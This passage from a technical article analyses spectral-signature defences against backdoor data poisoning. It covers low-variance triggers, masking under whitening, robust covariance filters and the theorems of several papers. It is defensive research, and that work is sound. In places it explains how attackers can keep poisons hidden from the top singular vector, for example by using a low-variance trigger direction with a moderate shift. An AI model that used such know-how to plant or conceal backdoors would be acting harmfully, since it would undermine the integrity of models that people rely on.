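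The effect is strongest when all the poisons are at one point, but it also occurs when they vary less than the clean data along the top singular vector, provided that this vector is perpendicular to the shift and both groups are normally distributed. A smaller share of the poisons then reaches the extremes, so the algorithm deletes a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean examples. The theorem's assumptions already require the poisons to vary less than the clean data in every direction.

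Hayase and colleagues found that, in a real network under their single-pixel attack with between 64 and 256 poisons, retraining after the unwhitened defence produced a network that responded to the trigger more often than one with no defence. They attribute this to the removal of clean examples. However, with 125 poisons, deleting about 188 clean images and no poisons raises the poison fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The loss of the most unusual clean images, or ordinary variation between training runs, may account for some of the increase in trigger responses.

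### Chang's result on principal components

Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone studied backdoor attacks. The principal components of a dataset are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, ordered by eigenvalue. Researchers looking for clusters commonly kept the components with the largest eigenvalues and discarded the rest. In *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, Chang (1983) proved for a mixture of two normal distributions that this practice is not justified in general, because components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily account for more of the distance between the two subpopulations.

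Jolliffe gives Chang's formula for two groups with the same covariance. Let v_k be the k-th eigenvector of the overall covariance, computed without regard to groups, and let ℓ_k be its eigenvalue. The Mahalanobis distance between the groups along v_k increases with

θ_k = (v_k·Δ)² / ℓ_k.

The overall covariance is that of the defender's contaminated data. In the running example, its eigenvalues are 100 and 5.75. The first component has θ_1 = 0²/100 = 0, and the second has θ_2 = 10²/5.75, or about 17.4. All the distance between the groups lies along the second component, which accounts for about 5% of the total variance.

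The eigenvalue ℓ_k includes the variance that the shift itself adds. Removing that variance gives the squared distance in within-group standard deviations, θ_k/(1 − ε(1−ε)θ_k). For the second component, this is 17.4/(1 − 0.0475 × 17.4), or 100 with unrounded values, which agrees with ρ = 10.

The information that separates groups can also be split between the first and last principal components. Chang generated data from a 15-dimensional mixture of two groups, and *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) shows that the groups are not visible in plots of the first two components, only when the first is plotted against the last. Jolliffe cites an example from real data, a study of satellite images in seven spectral bands, in which the seventh component held less than 0.1% of the variance but was important for telling types of land cover apart.

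Jolliffe considers the problem less likely in cluster analysis than in comparisons that use only the variation within groups, because the overall covariance includes the difference between the groups. If that difference dominates, the first few components will show it. This is less reassuring for a defender, because the poisons are a small group. In the running example, the top singular vector would turn towards the line between the group means once they were 20 apart if the groups were equal in size, but they would have to be 46 apart if the poisons made up 5% of the data.

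A defender also cannot rank the components by θ_k. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues can be computed from the contaminated data, but the numerator depends on Δ, and computing Δ requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Chang's formula therefore explains why the top component can fail but does not identify which component to use instead.

### Whether attackers have reason to choose narrow directions

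Several theoretical papers conclude that a trigger of a given size works best along low-variance directions, so this failure is probably not limited to contrived data.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Ganghua Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who adds a fixed vector η, the trigger, to a random share of the inputs and gives them all the target label. The paper calls the attack successful if, as the number n of training examples grows, the poisoned model's expected loss on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's loss on clean inputs.

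Part of the poisoned model's loss is ordinary estimation error, which more data usually reduces. The rest comes from the region where triggered and clean inputs overlap, because similar inputs there have conflicting labels. The upper bound on this overlap loss uses the probability that a clean input lies more than ‖η‖/4 from its class mean along the direction of the trigger. The lower bound uses the density of clean inputs near the point to which the trigger moves the class mean. Both bounds become small when the trigger moves inputs to where clean inputs are rare.

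Their Theorem 3 applies this to two normally distributed classes with the same covariance Σ. The recommended trigger of a given length lies along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which clean inputs vary least. In that direction, the attack succeeds if the squared trigger length ‖η‖² is above some multiple of ln n and fails if it is below a smaller multiple. In the proof, both multiples are proportional to the smallest eigenvalue, so the required trigger length, measured in clean standard deviations along that direction, grows only as √(ln n).

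The proof contains a slip and proves somewhat less than the theorem states. The stated goal is to minimise ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, the squared Mahalanobis length of the trigger, but the chosen eigenvector maximises it. With the variances of the running example, a trigger of length 10 has a squared Mahalanobis length of 100 along the second axis and 1 along the first. The proof also compares directions by their bounds on the loss. This gives good reason to choose the lowest-variance direction, but doesn't rule out a lower actual loss in another direction.

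Theorem 4 treats the extreme case in which clean inputs do not vary at all in some direction. A trigger of any nonzero length along that direction can then succeed. The paper uses this result to explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work, since images tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Both theorems assume that the share of poisoned inputs stays fixed as the data set grows. They do not cover the case where that share shrinks towards zero, as when an attacker plants a few hundred examples in a very large data set.

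An earlier paper, *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021), studies how an attacker can change a model's parameters with the least effect on clean data. It similarly suggests placing the trigger on low-variance features, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word. The bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues added to handwritten digits is an example, because the corners of such images are almost always black.

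### Evidence from simulations and image classifiers

Ganghua Wang and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data with class means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 3 along the first axis and 1/2 along the second. They poisoned 20% of the 100 training examples and tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line between the class means. The classifier predicted each label from a weighted average of nearby training labels. Over 20 repetitions, longer triggers gave lower error on triggered inputs, and error was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the means.

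The direction perpendicular to the line between the class means was also the direction of least variance, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of low variance from the effect of orientation. A trigger along the line between the means can move inputs into the other class's region, where clean examples carry the opposite label, so it would be hard to learn even if the variance were the same in every direction. Placing the direction of least variance along that line would have tested the effect of variance more directly.

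They also examined four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. BadNets stamps a patch on the image, WaNet slightly warps it, and Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend are designed to keep poisoned and clean examples close together inside the network. For each dimension of the data, they divided the absolute difference between clean and poisoned examples by the standard deviation and plotted the result against the variance. WaNet and the two adaptive attacks produced larger relative changes in the low-variance dimensions, which the authors take as support for the theory.

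This evidence is weaker than it looks because dividing by the standard deviation inflates changes in low-variance dimensions relative to the others. A change of 1 in every dimension would give a relative change of 0.1 where the standard deviation is 10 and a relative change of 1 where it is 1. The plots show that these attacks move some low-variance dimensions a long way relative to their spread, but not that the attacks concentrate their changes there or that doing so makes them succeed.

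Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) test the theory more directly in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, poisoned 5% of the training set, and used eigenvectors of the images' covariance as triggers, all at the same strength. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack worked best along low-variance eigenvectors. Because only the trigger's direction changed, the result supports the theory better than a comparison of four differently built attacks does.

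They also derive the effect for a linear classifier trained with squared loss, assuming that the data are normal and that the trigger is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. For a trigger of strength s along an eigenvector with clean variance w, the average weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction is approximately

Ags / (B + Cgs²), with g = 1/(r + τw).

Here r is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and A, B, C and τ are positive quantities that do not depend on the trigger. A smaller variance w makes g larger, which increases the weight at every strength. Along a low-variance direction, the clean data do little to keep the classifier's weight small.

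The formula also qualifies the earlier finding that longer triggers work better. Ganghua Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, whereas Flynn and colleagues fix its strength at test time and vary only its strength in training. As s grows, the weight rises to a peak and then declines roughly as 1/s, because a very strong training trigger makes the poisons so easy to classify that they have little further influence on the classifier. The peak lies at s² = B/(Cg), so it shifts to a lower strength when the variance is smaller. An attacker who follows this theory would combine a low-variance direction with a moderate shift, both of which make the shift less likely to determine the top singular vector of the inputs.

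### From a trigger in the input to a shift in a layer

These results concern the space in which the attacker adds the trigger. Ganghua Wang and colleagues allow that space to be a network's features, but an attacker who can alter only images does not directly control the features. The spectral score depends on the mean shift at a layer of the trained network, and training can change both the length of that shift and how it compares with the clean variance.

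For example, suppose the running example describes the inputs to a linear layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 5. The clean variance along that axis becomes 25 and the mean shift becomes (0, 50). The poisons add 0.0475 × 2,500, or about 119, to the variance, for a total of about 144. This exceeds the 100 along the first axis, so the top singular vector now points along the second axis, the direction in which the poisons are shifted, even though clean data still varies less along it. The Mahalanobis separation stays at 10 because an invertible linear map doesn't change it. Real networks are nonlinear and discard information, so they can change the Mahalanobis separation as well.

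Such amplification would help explain why Tran and colleagues found the poisons in the learned representations but not in the raw images. But a trigger's length in the input does not determine what the network learns from it. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rank triggers by their Mahalanobis length in input space. They treat as a separate question whether the network learns to associate the trigger with the target label, which depends on the number of poisons and the course of training.

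In attacks that mislabel images, the mean shift includes more than the trigger's effect. If aeroplanes with a grey pixel are labelled as birds, for example, the shift also includes any difference between aeroplanes and ordinary birds that remains at that layer. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) isolates the trigger's effect by comparing the average features of the same images with and without the trigger. The resulting direction depends on both the model and the trigger, so it must be recomputed if a defence changes the model.

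Measurements of trained layers are better evidence than theories about inputs. Hayase and colleagues report that in real data the poisons' signature "commonly hides in such low-variance directions", and that this defeated the unwhitened algorithm in most of the attacks they tried. In one example, they split 250 poisons into two groups, each with its own trigger pixel. When they projected the representations onto the top two singular vectors, the poisons were indistinguishable from the clean examples. They could find the plane that best separated the poisons only because they knew which examples were poisoned, and the representations had a smaller variance in that plane.

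Splitting the poisons probably contributed to the failure too, since each half adds less variance along its own direction than the whole group would add along a single one. The top singular vector can still detect a shift along a fairly low-variance direction if the shift is large enough, as it did for nearly all of the 500 planes labelled as birds.

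## Whitening with a covariance that includes the poisons

Whitening with the clean covariance would expose a shift along a low-variance direction, but the defender has only the contaminated covariance Σ. Whitening with Σ fails in two ways. The whitened data no longer have a direction of greatest variance, and the poisons inflate the variance used to measure their own distance.

### Every direction ends up with variance 1

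Whitening replaces each representation h with z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ). The covariance of the whitened data is Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix, so the variance is the same in every direction. Software will still return a top singular vector, but rounding errors or the order of the coordinates determine which one.

In the running example, with clean variances of 100 and 1, 5% poisons and a shift of (0, 10), the contaminated variance along the second axis is 5.75, of which 1 comes from the spread within the groups and 4.75 from the shift. Whitening divides both parts by 5.75, leaving 0.174 and 0.826, which sum to 1. The first axis also has variance 1 after whitening, all of it from the spread within the groups, so a defender who looks only at the whitened variances cannot tell the two axes apart.

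Relative to the spread within each group, the poisons are as far from the clean data as they were before whitening. Along the second axis, the clean mean is now −0.21 and the poisoned mean is 3.96. The standard deviation within each group is 0.42, so the means are still about ten standard deviations apart. But the defender can no longer use variance to find this separation.

### How far away the poisons can appear

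A defender could give up on directions and score each example by its whitened length, which is its Mahalanobis distance under the contaminated covariance. This does retain some signal. Suppose that the two groups have the same covariance, so that Σ = Σ_c + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a multiple of bbᵀ:

(A + c bbᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − c A⁻¹bbᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + c bᵀA⁻¹b).

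Put A = Σ_c, b = Δ and c = ε(1−ε), and multiply by Δᵀ on the left and Δ on the right. Since ΔᵀΣ_c⁻¹Δ = ρ², this gives

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = ρ² − cρ⁴/(1 + cρ²) = ρ²/(1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²).

The poisoned mean lies (1−ε)Δ from the overall mean, so its squared distance is

(1−ε)²ρ² / (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²).

In the running example this is 90.25/5.75, or 15.7, whereas the true ρ² is 100. Most of the reduction comes from the denominator. The shift of the mean towards the poisons multiplies ρ² by (1−ε)², which lowers it by only about 10%.

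As ρ grows, the numerator and denominator both grow, and the squared distance rises toward (1−ε)/ε, the number of clean examples per poison, without reaching it.

| Mahalanobis separation ρ | True ρ² | Apparent, ε = 1% | Apparent, ε = 5% | Apparent, ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.3 | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 79.0 | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 98.0 | 19.0 | 4.0 |
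| Ceiling | | 99 | 19 | 4 |

The ceiling holds without assuming equal covariances. If the poisoned mean lies m from the overall mean along some direction, the clean mean must lie εm/(1−ε) on the other side to balance it. These displacements contribute εm² + ε²m²/(1−ε) = εm²/(1−ε) to the variance, and any spread within the groups adds more, so m² divided by the variance is at most (1−ε)/ε.

More poisons lower the ceiling. With 5,000 clean examples, the ceiling is 20 for 250 poisons and 10 for 500. By contrast, in the unwhitened algorithm of Tran and colleagues, extra poisons at the same distance make detection easier because they add variance.

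### Masking

Statisticians call this effect masking. *The Distribution of Robust Distances* traces the problem to a 1936 paper by Pearson and Chandra Sekar, and notes that the ordinary distance will identify a single sufficiently outlying point but fails for clusters of outliers. The ceiling on the squared distance explains the difference, since one outlier among 1,000 points can reach 999, but 50 outliers at the same place can reach only 19. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren proposed the standard remedy in *Unmasking Multivariate Outliers and Leverage Points* (1990), computing the distances from highly robust estimates of the mean and covariance.

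The same limit appears in regression, where the leverage of a case measures how unusual its predictors are. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University state that r cases with identical predictors have a leverage of at most 1/r each, which masks groups of influential cases. The SAS documentation page *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* gives Rousseeuw and van Zomeren's conversion, in which leverage equals the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by n − 1, plus 1/n. For 50 identical cases among 1,000, the squared distance is therefore at most 999 × (1/50 − 1/1000), or 18.98. This is slightly below 19 because the conversion uses a covariance that divides by n − 1.

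*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows masking in a set of 59 Italian wines, each measured on 13 constituents. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flag none of the wines, but with a robust covariance estimate, seven clearly stand out and some others are mild outliers. However large a shift the seven wines share, the ordinary squared distance of their mean is at most about 7.4, because the other 52 wines are too few to allow more. This is well below the usual cutoff of 24.7 for 13 variables (the 97.5% point of a chi-squared distribution).

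Outliers can also change the shape of the covariance. For two of the constituents, malic acid and proline, Hubert and colleagues find an ordinary correlation of −0.37 and a robust one of 0.10. Eight outlying wines produced the apparent trend, but the ordinary distances show only three mild outliers. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) gives a similar warning about a production run of pressed metal plates. The ordinary distances pick out a few isolated parts, but they could miss a whole group of deformed plates, because the group would change the mean and covariance in a way that makes its own distances small.

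### Scoring by direction and scoring by distance

Shuaiqi Wang and colleagues argue that whitening with a non-robust covariance fails as a defence. They reuse their construction in which all the poisons sit at one point along a narrow direction u. After this whitening, they say, all directions have the same variance, so the top principal component is a uniformly random direction v, which is nearly perpendicular to u when the dimension d is high.

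For a score that depends on a single direction, this is essentially right. However, the stated bound, v·u ≤ 2/d with high probability, is too small, though it would be reasonable for the square of v·u. The squared inner product of a random unit vector with u averages 1/d, so the inner product is typically about 1/√d. At d = 32, this is 0.18, while the stated bound is 0.06. The correction hardly helps the defender, because with 5% poisons and ρ = 10, a random direction in 32 dimensions would be close enough to u to put the poisons among the deleted examples only about once in 100 attempts.

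The argument does not apply to scoring by distance. In the two-dimensional running example, deleting the 75 examples with the largest ordinary Mahalanobis distances would remove practically all 50 poisons, because the poisons' apparent squared distance of 15.7 is still far above the clean average of about 1.2. The unwhitened spectral score removed fewer than four of them.

This advantage fades as the dimension grows, because each added dimension adds about 1 to every example's squared distance, along with random variation. If the two groups have equal covariances, a randomly chosen poison in the running example has a larger ordinary distance than a randomly chosen clean example about 91% of the time in 32 dimensions, but only about 64% of the time in 512. With the true clean mean and covariance, the figure in 512 dimensions would be 98%. Detection is even harder in the construction of Wang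 and colleagues, where the poisons do not vary at all. Their squared distance stays at 15.8 while that of the clean examples averages about d, so beyond about 16 dimensions the poisons have a smaller squared distance than the average clean example. If the defender scored by distance alone, the same would happen beyond 100 dimensions even with the true clean covariance.

In *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) prove a general version of this for normally distributed groups with equal covariances. The difference between the squared distances of an outlier and a regular point has a mean that does not depend on the dimension and a standard deviation that grows as twice the square root of the dimension. This implies that the probability of the outlier having the larger distance falls towards one half, not towards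 zero as they conclude, so the ranking becomes random rather than reversed.

The defence of Hayase and colleagues uses a score that lies between the two kinds. Their quantum entropy (QUE) score is zᵀQz/Tr(Q), where z is a whitened representation, S is the covariance of the whitened data, and

Q = exp(β(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)).

Here ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S. At β = 0, the matrix Q is the identity, and the score is the squared distance divided by the number of dimensions. As β increases, the score approaches the squared projection on the top eigenvector, the case that Wang and colleagues analyse. After ordinary whitening, S = I, so for any positive β the exponent is zero divided by zero and the score is undefined. In practice, rounding errors would determine it.

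### Reweighting the whitened data

Properties other than variance can also reveal a direction. In *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, Brubaker and Vempala (2008) deliberately whiten with the ordinary covariance and then look for the structure that remains. Their algorithm weights each whitened point z by exp(−‖z‖²/(2α)), which is smaller for points farther from the centre, and recomputes the mean and second moments with these weights. Because α is at least d/w, where w is a lower bound on the smaller group's share of the points, the weights fall off slowly.

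They explain the idea with two well-separated spherical groups. Whitening compresses the data along the line between the means, so the groups become thin in that direction and wide in every other, like two parallel pancakes. The effect of the weights then depends on the relative sizes of the groups.

If the groups are equal, they sit at equal distances on either side of the centre, so by symmetry the weighting doesn't move the mean, but it does change the second moments. When the pancakes are very thin, every point has a coordinate close to 1 or −1 along the line between the means, so no choice of weights can change the average square of that coordinate much. In the other directions the points spread out continuously, and giving the central ones more weight reduces the average square, so the line between the means becomes the direction of greatest second moment.

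If one group is much larger, its mean lies close to the centre and the smaller group's mean lies far from it. Examples in the larger group then tend to get higher weights, which moves the weighted mean towards that group along the line between the two group means. This is the defender's situation when only a small share of the data is poisoned. In the running example, with α = 2/0.05 = 40, a typical poison keeps about 82% of the weight of a typical clean example at the same first coordinate. The weighted mean moves slightly along the second axis, from 0 to about −0.035, and not at all along the first. The second axis is exactly the direction of the shift that the unwhitened top singular vector did not capture.

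The algorithm uses the weighted mean as its direction if the mean's length exceeds √w/(32α), here about 0.0002, and otherwise uses the top principal component of the weighted data. It then projects the points onto that direction and cuts at the largest gap between −1/2 and 1/2, if that gap is at least 1/4. In the running example it would make no cut, because the clean examples fill most of that interval. A defender would do better to keep the direction but delete the examples with the largest squared projections onto it, which would remove nearly all the poisons.

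### What the guarantee costs when poisons are few

For two normally distributed groups, Brubaker and Vempala prove that their algorithm separates them if some direction v satisfies

|v·Δ| ≥ C (√(vᵀΣ_c v) + √(vᵀΣ_p v)) L / w².

C is an unspecified constant, and L is the square root of a logarithm that grows slowly as w or the permitted error shrinks. The condition does not include the largest variance in the data. It is also affine-invariant, so an invertible linear map of the data, such as a change of units in one coordinate, does not affect whether it holds. Earlier spectral methods were not affine-invariant, and Brubaker and Vempala note that for any mixture a previous algorithm could separate, some linear map would make that algorithm fail.

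When the two covariances are equal, the largest value of |v·Δ|/√(vᵀΣ_c v) over all directions v is ρ. The condition then becomes ρ ≥ 2CL/w², which is a requirement on Mahalanobis separation and does not need a robust estimate.

The guarantee for isotropic PCA requires a separation that grows as 1/w². If the defender knows the poison fraction and sets w = ε, this factor is 4 for groups of equal size, 121 for 500 poisons among 5,500 examples and 441 for 250 among 5,250. Halving the number of poisons therefore nearly quadruples the required separation. In the lemma of Tran and colleagues, the required length of the shift grows only as 1/√ε, so the same change raises it by about 40%. The two thresholds can't be compared directly because of the unknown constant, but the guarantee for isotropic PCA deteriorates much faster as poisons become rare. It is only a sufficient condition, and in the running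 example the direction can be correct at a separation of 10, where 1/w² is 400.

### Fourth moments

Archimbaud and colleagues also start from the ordinary covariance, but they give distant points more weight instead of less. They average ‖z‖²zzᵀ/(d + 2) over the whitened points z, which gives a matrix of fourth moments that equals the identity when the data are normal. The top eigenvector of this matrix is the candidate direction.

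For two normal groups with equal covariances, the eigenvalue along the shift is 1 + κ/(d + 2), and all the others are 1. Here κ is the excess kurtosis, which measures how much heavier the tails are along the shift than those of a normal distribution:

κ = ε(1−ε)[1 − 6ε(1−ε)]ρ⁴ / (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²)².

κ is positive when ε is below (3 − √3)/6, about 21%, which matches Archimbaud and colleagues' limit. In the running example κ is about 10.3, so the eigenvalue along the second axis is 3.6 and the top eigenvector identifies the poisons. In 512 dimensions the same κ would raise the eigenvalue only to 1.02, which is much harder to distinguish from sampling noise.

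If the clean examples in a class split into two equal halves, the unwhitened top singular vector can align with the line between the halves. The top eigenvector here would not align with that line, because κ is negative along it.

Archimbaud and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 outliers among 1,000 points. The table gives the average share of outliers detected over five designs, including one with outliers six standard deviations away along the narrowest direction.

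| Dimensions | Ordinary Mahalanobis distance | Robust Mahalanobis distance | Fourth-moment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| 25 | 73% | 91% | 91% |
| 50 | 52% | 75% | 76% |

The fourth-moment method did as well as the robust distance and flagged under 1% of regular points, compared with nearly 2%. But the regular points in these simulations were normally distributed, as the method assumes. Clean data with heavy tails in some direction also raise the fourth moment there, just as a small group of poisons does.

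In a test on 902 electronic parts with 88 measurements each, the first component alone identified both of the parts that had been returned as defective, with no false alarms. The two automatic rules for choosing the number of components kept 14 and 50, and raised 39 and 87 false alarms. Archimbaud and colleagues attribute the excess to regular parts that do not follow a normal distribution. Masking was not the problem, since the ceiling for two outliers among 902 points is 450. Both Mahalanobis distances also found the two defective parts, but the ordinary distance raised 119 false alarms and the robust one raised 243.

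## Whitening with a robust estimate: the condition becomes Mahalanobis separation

Whitening with the contaminated covariance fails because it divides out the variance that the poisons add. A robust estimate can be close enough to the clean covariance that whitening with it keeps this added variance while equalizing the clean variance across directions, which could otherwise obscure it.

### If the defender knew the clean covariance

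Let w = Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ be the mean shift after whitening with the clean covariance, so that its length is ρ. If the two groups have equal covariances, the mixture identity gives the covariance of the whitened data as

I + ε(1−ε)wwᵀ.

The variance is 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ² along w and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The top singular vector therefore lies along w for any ρ above zero, however much the clean variances differed before whitening. In the running example, the variance is now 5.75 along the second axis and 1 along the first. Deleting the 75 examples with the highest spectral scores removes nearly all 50 poisons and about 25 clean examples.

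Whitening makes alignment automatic but does not guarantee the gap. With 5% poisons and normal data, the same rule deletes 19% of the poisons at ρ = 1, 48% at ρ = 2, 77% at ρ = 3, 94% at ρ = 4 and 99% at ρ = 5. In a finite sample, random variation can also hide a small rise in variance.

### Fisher's direction, found without labels

Projecting a whitened representation onto w gives

w·Σ_c^(−1/2)(h − μ) = (Σ_c⁻¹Δ)·(h − μ),

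so it amounts to projecting the original representation onto Σ_c⁻¹Δ. Statisticians know this direction from discriminant analysis, the task of telling labelled groups apart. As Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher Discriminant Subspace Beyond the Case of Two*, Fisher proposed in 1936 to look for the linear function that maximises the variability between groups relative to the variability within them. For two normal groups with the same covariance, the answer is Σ_c⁻¹Δ. The means are ρ standard deviations apart along it, and no other direction separates them by more.

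Fisher's direction, Σ_c⁻¹Δ, generally differs from the direction of the shift Δ. In the running example, the shift is (7.1, 7.1) and the clean variances are 100 and 1. The clean standard deviation along the shift is about 7.1, so the means are only 1.4 standard deviations apart in that direction. Fisher's direction is (0.071, 7.1), which is within one degree of the second axis, and the means are 7.1 standard deviations apart along it. A defender who knew Δ and projected onto it would therefore do much worse than one who also used the clean covariance.

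Fisher's method requires knowing which group each example belongs to. A defender who whitens with Σ_c gets the same direction from the top singular vector without group labels, but the difficult step is then estimating Σ_c.

### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator from Diakonikolas and colleagues. The estimator is a filter that repeatedly deletes suspicious points and recomputes the covariance of the rest.

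1. Replace the examples with differences between pairs of examples. As Diakonikolas and Kane note, this removes the unknown mean. Differences between clean examples have mean zero and covariance 2Σ_c, and at most a share of about 2ε of all the differences involve a poison.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the differences and whiten with it. Delete any whose whitened length is implausibly large for the number of dimensions.
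3. Among the quadratic functions of the whitened data, find the one with the greatest variance. The functions are scaled so that each would have variance 1 if the data were normal.
4. If the greatest variance is close enough to 1, stop and return half the current covariance. Otherwise, delete the points at which the function takes more extreme values than normal data would allow, and return to step 2.

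Step 3 works because the covariance of a normal distribution with mean zero fixes its fourth moments. Whitening with the ordinary covariance hides the poisons from any check on second moments, but the fourth moments still differ from those of a normal distribution. In the running example, let y be the second coordinate of a whitened difference. The function (y² − 1)/√2 has a variance of about 3.6, whereas it would be 1 if y were normal. Its extreme values come almost entirely from pairs of one clean example and one poison, which make up 9.5% of all pairs. Once the filter deletes those pairs, the variance of the differences along the second axis falls from 11.5 to about 2, twice the clean variance.

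For normal clean data and a number of examples of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that with probability at least 9/10 the estimate Σ̂ satisfies

‖Σ_c^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ_c^(−1/2) − I‖_F ≤ Cε log(1/ε)

for some constant C. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bound implies that in every direction the estimated variance is within a share Cε log(1/ε) of the clean variance.

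Whitening needs a relative guarantee of this kind. Suppose the covariance estimate in the running example were too high by 5 in every direction. It would be only 5% too high on the first axis, but would give 6 instead of 1 on the second. After whitening, the two axes would have variances of about 0.95 and 0.96, and the poisons would again not stand out. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm by Lai, Rao and Vempala guarantees its covariance estimate only in a weaker measure that depends on the units of the coordinates.

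No estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order than ε, so the filter is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) remove that factor, but when the covariance is unknown, their algorithm's running time grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

The constants in the theory are too cautious to use directly. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a straightforward implementation of the original filter removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios, so they adjusted the deletion threshold until the filter removed between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. In simulations with 5% noise, up to 100 dimensions and 200 examples per dimension, the tuned filter's error exceeded that of the clean points' own covariance by only about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions. The algorithm of Lai and colleagues had an excess error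 between 0.1 and 2.

### The theorem for the whitened defence

Shuaiqi Wang and colleagues combine this estimator with the spectral score in what they describe as the first theoretical justification for backdoor defences based on robust covariance estimation. Each point in their theorem is a client's average representation, but the argument applies equally to individual examples. They write α for the poison fraction ε. The assumptions are:

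- The clean and poisoned representations with the target label are independent draws from two normal distributions, with covariances Σ_c and Σ_p.
- In every direction, the poisons' variance is at most ξ times the clean variance, for some ξ below 1. Formally, ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)Σ_pΣ_c^(−1/2)‖ ≤ ξ < 1, where the norm is the largest eigenvalue.
- The number of examples n is at least of order d²/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, and ε is below some constant.
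- The Mahalanobis separation satisfies ρ ≥ c_m√(log(1/ε) + ξ).

Here m is any positive whole number the defender chooses, and c_m is a constant that depends only on m. By the theorem, with probability 9/10, the poison fraction after filtering is at most c′_m ε^m, where c′_m is another constant. With m = 3 and ε = 5%, ε^m is 0.0125%, or one example in 8,000.

The largest clean variance does not appear in the condition, and the poisons' variance has little effect on it. At ε = 5%, log(1/ε) is 3.0, so raising ξ from 0 to 1 increases the required separation by only 15%. The theorem identifies Mahalanobis separation as the quantity that matters and shows how the required separation grows as poisons become rarer. It does not certify the defence for a particular data set, because the constants c_m and c′_m are unspecified and the sample requirement is far beyond the 5,000 or so examples per class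 in CIFAR-10.

### Why the poison fraction cancels

The proof first shows alignment. After whitening with the robust estimate, the contaminated covariance is approximately

(1−ε)I + εΣ̃_p + ε(1−ε)w̃w̃ᵀ,

where Σ̃_p and w̃ are the poisons' covariance and the mean shift after the same whitening. For a large enough sample, the error in this approximation is of order ε log(1/ε). The term (1−ε)I is the same in every direction, so subtracting it changes no eigenvector. What remains is the shift's contribution, of size ε(1−ε)‖w̃‖², plus a disturbance of order ε(log(1/ε) + ξ) from the estimation error and the poisons' own spread.

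The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a disturbance can turn an eigenvector. Applied here, it bounds the sine of the angle between the top singular vector v and w̃ by a constant times the disturbance divided by the shift's contribution. Both are proportional to ε, which cancels and leaves

sin(angle) ≤ c(log(1/ε) + ξ)/‖w̃‖².

As the poison fraction ε falls, the shift adds less variance, but the robust estimator's error, which scales as ε log(1/ε), also shrinks. For ρ = 10, the added variance is about 32 times ε log(1/ε) when 5% of the examples are poisons, 19 times when 0.5% are, and 13 times when 0.05% are. Without whitening, the added variance shrinks while the clean variances that compete with it stay the same size.

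The theorem's condition on ρ, with a large enough constant, makes v·w̃ at least half the length of w̃. The rest of the proof shows that the poisons lie beyond the deletion threshold along v. The algorithm deletes 1.5εn examples, of which at most εn are poisons, so between 0.5εn and 1.5εn are clean. Since the whitened clean data are nearly standard normal along v, each tail beyond the threshold holds between about ε/4 and 3ε/4 of them. At ε = 5%, the threshold is between 1.8 and 2.2 standard deviations from the clean mean. For small ε, it grows in proportion to √log(1/ε).

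If the separation is a large enough multiple of √log(1/ε), the poisoned mean lies beyond the threshold by at least s√log(1/ε) for some s > 0. The poisons' standard deviation along v is at most about √ξ, so by the normal tail bound, at most a fraction ε^(s²/(2ξ)) of them fall short of the threshold. Requiring a larger multiple increases s, so the defender can make the exponent as large as needed.

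One step in the published argument assumes the robust estimate of the clean mean is accurate to order ε/d along v. No robust estimator can guarantee this, because Diakonikolas and Kane give a lower bound of order ε on the error in any dimension. The result still holds, because the error the estimator guarantees, of order ε√log(1/ε), moves the threshold only slightly. The restriction ξ < 1 also looks stronger than necessary. It excludes the running example, in which the two groups have equal covariances, but the same proof would work for any fixed bound on ξ if the constants could depend on that bound.

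### The two conditions side by side

The lemma that Tran and colleagues prove for the unwhitened score and the theorem of Wang and colleagues differ in several respects at once.

| | Unwhitened score (Tran and colleagues) | Robustly whitened score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε | ρ² ≥ c_m²(log(1/ε) + ξ) |
| Unit of length | Largest standard deviation in any direction | Clean standard deviation in each direction |
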